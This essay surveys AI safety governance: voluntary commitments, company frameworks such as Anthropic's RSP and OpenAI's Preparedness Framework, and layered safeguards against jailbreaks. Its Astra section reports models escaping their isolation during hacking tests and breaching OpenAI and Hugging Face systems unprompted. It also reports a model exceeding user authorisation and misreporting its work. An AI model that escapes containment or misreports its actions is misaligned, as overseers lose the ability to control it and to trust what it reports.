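Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, thinks people worried about AI put too much emphasis on pre-deployment evaluations and company commitments. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he said that AI abilities had improved fairly smoothly, so a developer that knows how much computing power and labour it is using can roughly predict how capable its next model will be. If a dangerous jump between two models is unlikely, testing every model just before launch reveals little new.

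Shah objected to firm commitments because the best way to make AI safe keeps changing. A few years earlier, some researchers wanted developers to train models on more writing about AI safety so the models could help with safety research. Many now want to remove such writing, since it may teach a model how a malicious AI behaves or how people plan to catch one. A company that had promised to add it would have been stuck with a bad idea. Shah would rather develop ways for experts to oversee companies.

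Shah still supports some testing before release. He pointed out that small changes late in training can make a model much more inclined to behave badly, even if its abilities hardly change. Google DeepMind therefore checks before every launch whether a model will, for example, help write a suicide note or incite violence, and does not launch it if the results are bad enough. He also thought that developers whose safety argument depends on a model's good intentions should test those intentions before launch.

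Shah knows the practical difficulties better than most critics, though his employer would also benefit from fewer promises and fewer tests on a deadline. Anthropic has already done something close to what his argument suggests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic still tested the new model.

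The best reply starts from Shah's premise that progress has been smooth. People know this because they have kept testing models, and a smooth average can hide sudden changes in particular skills, such as GPT-3's jump in arithmetic. A model can be no more capable overall than its predecessor and still be better at finding flaws in software. Regular tests during development would catch many of these changes without delaying a launch, but only if the company tests the same abilities often enough and lets outsiders see the results.

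Release also gives outsiders one of their few chances to examine a model while the company can still change its plans. The chance can be small, as when METR (2026) had ten business days to examine Claude Opus 5.5, used five tasks, and did not try to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold. But if a company gives no date by which it expects to have test results, it could put off the awkward tests indefinitely. A company can meet Shah's objection by promising to test for an ability and publish the results, while leaving itself free to replace the test when a better one appears.

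The argument for testing before release is strongest when a developer lets people download the model. Shah noted that companies can respond to problems after launch by changing filters outside the model, which is much easier than retraining it. A developer can't do this once other people have their own copies.

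## Voluntary commitments to governments, from 2023

The White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Britain and South Korea soon did the same, although all three governments could have tried to pass laws instead.

### Why governments asked for promises

Governments obtained voluntary commitments faster than they passed laws. President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and the companies made their commitments within three months. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024.

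An American law would also have needed votes from both parties, because Republicans controlled the House of Representatives and Democrats controlled the Senate. The White House called the promises a "critical step" in a fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Congress passed no general AI safety law before Biden left office in January 2025.

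In Britain, the governing party had a large enough majority to pass a law, but officials were unsure what it should require. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued shortly before hosting the first AI summit that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Voluntary commitments let companies try different methods while governments learned.

The companies were willing to make these promises, partly because they required little that was new from the leading ones. OpenAI, for instance, had already let outsiders test GPT-4. Leung had argued in 2018 that companies behave better when they hope to prevent regulation, and the White House gave them this incentive by announcing its plans for new rules together with the promises.

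### The White House commitments

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises. The main ones were to test models before release, partly with independent experts; to share information about risks with governments and each other; and to protect unreleased model weights (the parameters, which a thief could use to run a copy). They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content and to report publicly what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

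The companies' promises covered less than the announcement suggested. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, so it left out GPT-4. The White House also did not specify how much testing was enough or what result should stop a release.

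The companies said they would keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues. Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, and his successor revoked it in January 2025. The promises were not revoked, but nobody had set up a way to check whether the companies kept them.

### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Governments and companies also agreed that states should test new models before release, partly through the new government AI institutes.

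Four leading developers agreed to give access for these tests, though Britain's institute had no power to require it. Politico reported the following April that three of them had not yet given the institute access to a model before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Britain and South Korea asked companies for more specific commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including all seven of the first White House signatories. Others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Zhipu, a Chinese company, signed even though the Chinese government did not sign the summit's main declaration.

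Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. These promises went well beyond those made to the White House because they committed companies to act on bad test results.

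The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), still let companies set their own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate". They could also withhold some commercially sensitive details, and change their approach if they publicly explained why. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 countries would develop shared thresholds. These could have taken the most important choice away from companies, but companies were still setting their own thresholds in 2026.

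*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that the Seoul promises drew on policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The summit asked the rest of the industry to adopt similar frameworks.

### Evidence on the White House promises

Wang and colleagues checked in the most detail whether companies kept their promises. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether a company stores its weights securely, limits access to staff who need it, and has a programme to detect insider threats.

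The researchers then searched documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45.

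| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Research AI's risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by red teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

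The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues gave Palantir no marks for protecting weights in one part of the paper and full marks in another. The top score, for the labelling promise, is too generous because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and most of these got full marks automatically. Without that promise, the average over the other 26 questions falls to about 47 percent.

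The low score for red teaming matters most because this promise is the closest to dangerous-capability evaluations. Only seven of the 16 companies had published enough evidence that they red-teamed their own models, and only OpenAI and Anthropic could show testing that covered every type of risk on the White House's list. Those two were also the only companies with evidence of sharing unpublished information with the government, through agreements that let the American institute examine their models.

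A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company kept a promise, but the company may have kept it without publishing any. Only one of the eight promises was about informing the public, and a company with excellent security has good reason to keep the details from thieves. Still, at least five companies published something about how they protected their model weights, so the others probably could have too.

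High scores can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something that worked against it. For example, Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting images of abuse.

Public documents also cannot show that a promise changed what a company did. OpenAI had red-teamed its models before July 2023, and all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. The companies that signed first may have scored higher because they were already doing more of what the White House asked.

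Wang and colleagues recommended that governments ask for specific actions, tailor them to each company's business, and require public progress reports. Some companies had promised to protect model weights although they hardly developed models. The White House's 2024 commitments on AI-generated sexual images were better tailored, with different duties for Meta and Microsoft because they run different services.

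### Evidence on the Seoul promises

The Seoul promise was easier to check because each company had to publish a framework by 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 had not fulfilled every part of the promise. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. A company could publish a framework and still fail this strict standard.

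By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 published frameworks, ten from the 16 companies that originally signed at Seoul and two from Magic and Nvidia, which signed later. Of the other six original signatories, Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones. Two more companies that signed later, 01.AI and MiniMax, had not published frameworks either. They and Zhipu are the three Chinese signatories, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found that none of the three had published one.

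The timing suggests that the promise had some effect. In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled that year. All 12 had published theirs by May, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), so at most about five had one at the start of the year. About seven companies therefore published their first framework within a few months of the deadline, and METR's list did not grow again that year. The deadline may not have been the only cause, because the EU was drafting a code of practice that also asks for frameworks.

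Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, ranging from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The companies had never promised to meet the standards of those industries, so the scores do not measure whether they kept their commitments.

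According to the Seoul text, it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold. But Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and the companies often used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. The companies had also promised to explain any changes publicly, but Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

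The promise to pause was the hardest to keep. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. This does not prove that any company released a model above its own threshold, but the Seoul promise made no exception for competition.

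Armstrong and colleagues' race model would predict this retreat, because a team that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, but only if leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. Company promises had faced the same problem that made Dafoe interested in agreements between rivals.

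### Paris and New Delhi

Later summits asked companies for less on safety. The main statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 emphasised sustainability, human rights and inclusion, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Britain wanted more clarity on global governance and more about national security, while the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could hold back innovation. In *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in the Seoul one, 6 in the Paris one and none in the New Delhi declaration of February 2026.

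Counting words slightly exaggerates the change, because the New Delhi declaration does discuss secure and trustworthy AI, and one of the summit's working groups proposed a shared collection of safety tests for developing countries. The declaration also had the widest support of any in the series, with 92 countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, though a declaration that asks for less is easier to sign.

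Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, made two new promises in New Delhi. They would publish anonymous statistics on how people use their AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and the economy. They would also test their models better in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. Neither promise limits how dangerous a model may be. The first resembles Clark's 2018 proposal that the government track AI's economic effects.

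*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it "a good sign" that companies had promised anything, and hoped that binding international agreements would follow. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors but left them out of the official result. The American delegation rejected central oversight of AI altogether.

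### Promises as a basis for law

The political case against voluntary commitments is that they leave companies in charge of everything. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) judged six ways of governing AI by six standards from political theory. Voluntary commitments did worst, failing four. No democratic body authorised them. No outside body can demand an explanation or punish a breach, and the people affected cannot challenge a company's decision. If a company's safety staff leave, nobody else takes over their work.

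Rost acknowledges that the companies did more than any law required. His ratings are one person's judgement, and most of the failures result directly from the commitments being voluntary. These failures are a good reason not to rely on promises permanently, but they do not settle whether the promises of 2023 and 2024 achieved anything.

The best evidence that the voluntary commitments mattered is that legislators borrowed from them. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework, and California now requires large developers to publish one. Clark had suggested this path from norms to law in 2018. The Seoul text repeats the White House promises almost item by item as "current best practices", so governments were building on earlier promises before any became law.

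The Seoul summit probably made legislators' work easier, though they might have copied Anthropic's policy without it. Only a few companies wrote frameworks before the summit, but afterwards a company that had signed could hardly tell legislators that writing one was impossible.

The commitments may also have reduced the pressure for stricter laws. Nobody can tell how Congress would have acted without them, though it had struggled to regulate technology companies long before 2023.

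A law that enforces company promises can also be as vague as those promises. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that makes precise promises takes a bigger legal risk than one that promises to act "as appropriate", so the law gives companies a reason to promise less unless it also specifies what a framework must contain.

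## Company safety frameworks, from 2023

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before companies at the Seoul summit promised to write more frameworks. All three companies have since rewritten their rules. A promise to stop when safeguards fall behind models could hurt a company's business more than any other rule, and Anthropic withdrew its version in February 2026.

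### From a threshold to a release decision

A framework is made up of if-then commitments. If a model can do a particular dangerous thing, the company must have particular safeguards in place before it goes further. A model that clearly falls short of the threshold can go on sale with the usual protections. A model that reaches it needs stronger ones, and if these are not ready, the company has to wait. Waiting puts the company at a disadvantage because a rival may release a similar model in the meantime, so a framework's value depends largely on how firmly the company has promised to wait.

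Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, sets a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. Suppose a new model passes every quick written test of the relevant biology, but a laboratory trial of whether it helps beginners would take another eight weeks. Anthropic could not yet show that the model is below the threshold, so it would treat the model as having reached it, as a precaution.

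Anthropic then applies a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes the four layers it planned in October 2024. The company checks who its customers are, so that it can give trusted users, such as a vaccine laboratory, looser filters than the public. Classifiers, which are AI models trained to spot dangerous content, read each request and each answer as the main model writes it, and can cut the answer off. Afterwards, a model that needs little computing power scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. Staff also look for new "jailbreaks", tricks that get round the safeguards, and retrain the classifiers to catch them. Anthropic also has to protect the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without any filters. Its plans included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights and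 planting fake weights to lure intruders.

Several imperfect layers can add up to a strong defence. If the classifiers stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and later checks catch 80 percent of the rest, only 1 percent go unnoticed. This assumes the layers fail independently, but a trick that fools one classifier may well fool another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, reported that sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts got past models' safeguards about half the time. If every attempt had the same chance, each would succeed about 7 percent of the time. Blocking people who keep trying could therefore matter as much as improving the filters.

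In the last step, Anthropic's experts write a risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether it is good enough and tell the board. Until February 2026, the policy required Anthropic to hold a model back if the protections were inadequate, but in most circumstances the decision is now a matter of judgement.

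### Anthropic's revisions up to 2025

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic named tests in advance and planned to repeat them every three months. It also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, the research centre that grew out of Dafoe's group.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety margin between current models and a threshold, because nobody could measure one with confidence.

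At the same time, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and published its lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Few companies volunteer such details, but Anthropic dealt with the lateness by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. Its reason, that rushing makes tests worse, is sensible and might have persuaded a regulator, but Anthropic did not need a regulator's approval to make the change.

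In May 2025, about a week before first applying its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic narrowed it so that the company no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders, or against any insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that a few employees capable of stealing a model added little to it. That may be right, but because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it, outsiders have reason to wonder whether the deadline prompted the argument.

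Despite these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the policy's central commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI (2023) published its first framework as a beta and called it "a living document". The revised *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, April 2025) concentrates on three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. At "High", a model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At "Critical", a model could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

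According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI chose these dangers because it judged each to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion did not qualify, although the framework's first version had included a threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a harmful belief. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society's need to respond to persuasive AI did not excuse OpenAI from tracking it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later.

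The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the new version as clearer than the old one and much better on the risks of using misaligned models inside the company. But it considered the framework not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. Without a stated threshold, a company that requires only 60 percent confidence can truthfully say it judged its safeguards sufficient and release a model that a company requiring 99 percent would hold back.

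Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It runs early-warning tests so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches one. The company revised its framework in February and September 2025.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
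| Effect of reaching one | Planned protections and a published account of the risk | Safeguards before release, and during development at Critical | Stronger security and a reviewed argument that release is safe |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group, with a board committee overseeing | Internal councils |
| Allowance for competitors | Promises to delay only when well ahead, or when all close rivals are careful | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them | Warns that one company's security achieves much less if others do not match it |

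Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although they were the first danger to reach OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI also published a second document in May 2026, which it describes as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

### What outsiders can check

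In all three companies, employees decide whether a model is safe enough, and outsiders can mostly see the reasons only afterwards. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, what protections it uses and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It may remove sensitive passages but must disclose that it has done so. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so many people inside the company could object if the public version were misleading. Anthropic also promises not to use employment contracts to stop people raising safety concerns.

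Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The company chooses the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must approve them. The trust can also ask for a review at other times. Reviewers have 30 days to publish any disagreements, but Anthropic does not have to wait for them before a release. A separate yearly review covers only whether the company followed its procedures.

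In November 2026, OpenAI began letting outsiders examine its work from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors of OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They have a secure workspace at OpenAI, conversations with employees, a way to settle disputes, and cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest. This could reveal much more than testing a finished model, but it is a pilot that OpenAI set up and could end.

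Anthropic and Google DeepMind both draw on the "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Outsiders find such an argument harder to judge than a test score. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI researchers for adopting the term without enough of the practice. Engineers work on a safety case from the start of a machine's design until it goes out of service, while research on AI safety cases concentrates on whether a finished model is ready to release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision that managers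 have already made.

Anthropic's current policy calls for strong arguments where earlier versions listed specific controls. The company acknowledges that two developers may disagree about what makes an argument good. Relying on arguments lets the company respond to dangers it did not foresee, but it also makes a breach harder to prove.

### Frameworks in other companies and in China

At least 12 companies, all outside China, had a framework by November 2025. The fullest Chinese equivalent comes from the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with the consultancy Concordia AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes their July 2025 framework, which has "yellow lines", where a developer should add protections and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line concerns models that make it easier to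 obtain and spread harmful biological agents. The laboratory offered the framework as an example for companies to adopt.

Chinese companies have made more general promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them while they are in use. Five more joined in July 2025, when an industry body updated the text and added a promise to assess misuse in high-risk fields. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking, but has not published the results. These companies may do some of the same testing as their American competitors, but they have not said publicly which results would make them withhold a model.

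### The first stronger safeguards, 2025

Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened their protections that year. All three acted as a precaution, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons.

Anthropic's work to meet its ASL-3 standard is the best evidence that frameworks can change what a company does. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with pushing staff to develop more accurate classifiers, because they had to meet the standard. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies later installed similar classifiers for biological risks. Anthropic is judging its own policy, and it might have built the classifiers anyway to avoid lawsuits or a scandal. But it had described the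 kind of safeguards it would need more than six months in advance, so readers could compare the plan with the result.

Anthropic also found that it could run ASL-3 alone at a reasonable cost. It had the safeguards ready in time, so its promise to wait if they were not ready remained untested.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed another threshold, for automating AI research. But on 10 February 2026 it wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy.

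Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to invent a new biological weapon, it recommends that developers protect the weights at roughly the second-highest of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. It promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3 and applied to more kinds of use.

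Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that test results had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Stronger models had appeared by the time slower studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but an uncertain result was unlikely to persuade them. The second reason was the political climate, as governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that some safeguards looked impossible for one company to build alone. RAND had concluded that its highest security level was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the later safeguards in ways that were easy to meet, but it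 said that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, the careful one can no longer do useful safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company's next model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 6 percent chance. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 7.9 percent. If the careful company stops, it is 6 percent. Stopping is therefore safer even though the rival continues, unless the careful company makes the rival safer by staying in the race. In this example, it would have to cut the rival's risk to about 4.1 percent for staying to be as safe as stopping. Anthropic can point to the companies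 that copied its framework and filters as evidence of such an effect. But a strong competitor also gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and nobody has measured which influence is larger.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that it had always been able to revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had warned that it might drop important promises if other developers made no similar ones. The old promise was therefore weaker than many people thought, but it still had some force, because Anthropic would have had to change its rules publicly to break it, while a dangerous model was waiting for release.

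### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, both limited to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release as needed to make a strong safety case. If some competitors have or will soon have one, and all of them can show that they are controlling the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

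Neither promise applies when Anthropic and a careless rival are close together, which is the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Under the first promise, Anthropic may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, much as the leader in that model takes only as much care as its lead allows.

Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk assessment. The company must also acknowledge when it thinks one of its models is dangerous in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from other developers' models. These rules make it harder to use competition as a casual excuse, but they also give Anthropic a formal procedure for releasing a model it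 considers dangerous.

These promises take effect when a model crosses the research threshold, which Anthropic has redefined twice since February. Anthropic now considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. If more computing power and better methods together brought a ninefold gain in a normal year, double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain, equal to two normal years of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count as such a speed-up, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. Under this definition, AI could do most of a company's research without triggering the promises, as long as it could not replace the whole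 research staff and other obstacles kept the overall pace steady.

### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI faced the highest threshold in its own safety framework. During internal tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards turned down, its models escaped the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's without being told to. The testing itself caused some of the harm it was meant to assess, and checks before public release could not have prevented that.

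On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Staff had reached this conclusion the night before. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that by 18 August OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, and that its new monitoring was adding about 20 percent to computing costs. OpenAI was still citing the April 2025 rules when its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold because it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

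OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month with stronger safeguards. It had told the public its internal conclusion within a day of reaching it, and it used substantial computing power for monitoring. The episode also supports its critics, because the company began rewriting its rules just as a model reached the most demanding of them. The rewrite could make the rules stricter, though, and the Hugging Face breach was a good reason to do that.

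On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and telling them what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). IANS also reported that OpenAI had separately paused development of highly capable models while it examined its safeguards. Earlier that month, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

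So a leading company did give up a planned release of a major model for safety reasons. But Jain's reasons concerned the model's behavior, not the capabilities covered by the if-then thresholds in OpenAI's framework. The decision looks more like ordinary quality control with a high standard than an if-then commitment taking effect. Customers also dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to make the same decision. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost much less than it would have from an open-ended pause.

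### The objection from competition

Critics' main complaint is that a company that writes its own rules will loosen them when they put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise and OpenAI's 2025 clause on competitors both fit this complaint. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* described the clause as a sign of growing competitive pressure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set conditions for using it. Before relaxing a safeguard, the company would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the danger. It would also stay more protective than the rival. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met most of these conditions.

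Independent ratings were low even before Anthropic's rewrite. Stelling and colleagues' comparison of 12 frameworks ranked Anthropic's first with only about a third of full marks, when it still included the promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges. Competition would likely produce this pattern, but the companies might also have learned separately that their first rules were unworkable.

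The sharpest public criticism came on 18 November 2026, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision on pausing. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

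People with such different aims probably signed for different reasons, so the number of signatures is little help in judging which criticism is right. The statement also does not show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, several of which weakened similar promises and scored lower for their frameworks. Anthropic attracts this criticism partly because it has said more than most about the dangers. The charge of inconsistency is still serious. A company that believes self-improving AI could be catastrophic, and builds it because others will, needs good evidence that its participation reduces the danger.

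Anthropic answers in the policy that one developer cannot keep the whole industry safe and should not promise what it cannot deliver alone. It argues that achievable goals and published progress will improve its conduct more than rules it might have to abandon. Rohin Shah's objection to firm commitments is a partial defence of Google DeepMind, since a company that commits to methods too early may have to keep using bad ones. That is a good reason to revise a particular test or filter, but a weaker reason to drop a promise to stop, because such a promise need not specify any method.

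OpenAI replied partly by saying in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. In the longer term, it wants leading developers to slow down together, and governments to change developers' incentives and help monitor them. Anthropic likewise thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough. Both companies therefore accept much of the objection, and disagree with their critics mainly about what a company should do while no one else can make it stop.

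## Government institutes that test AI models, from 2023

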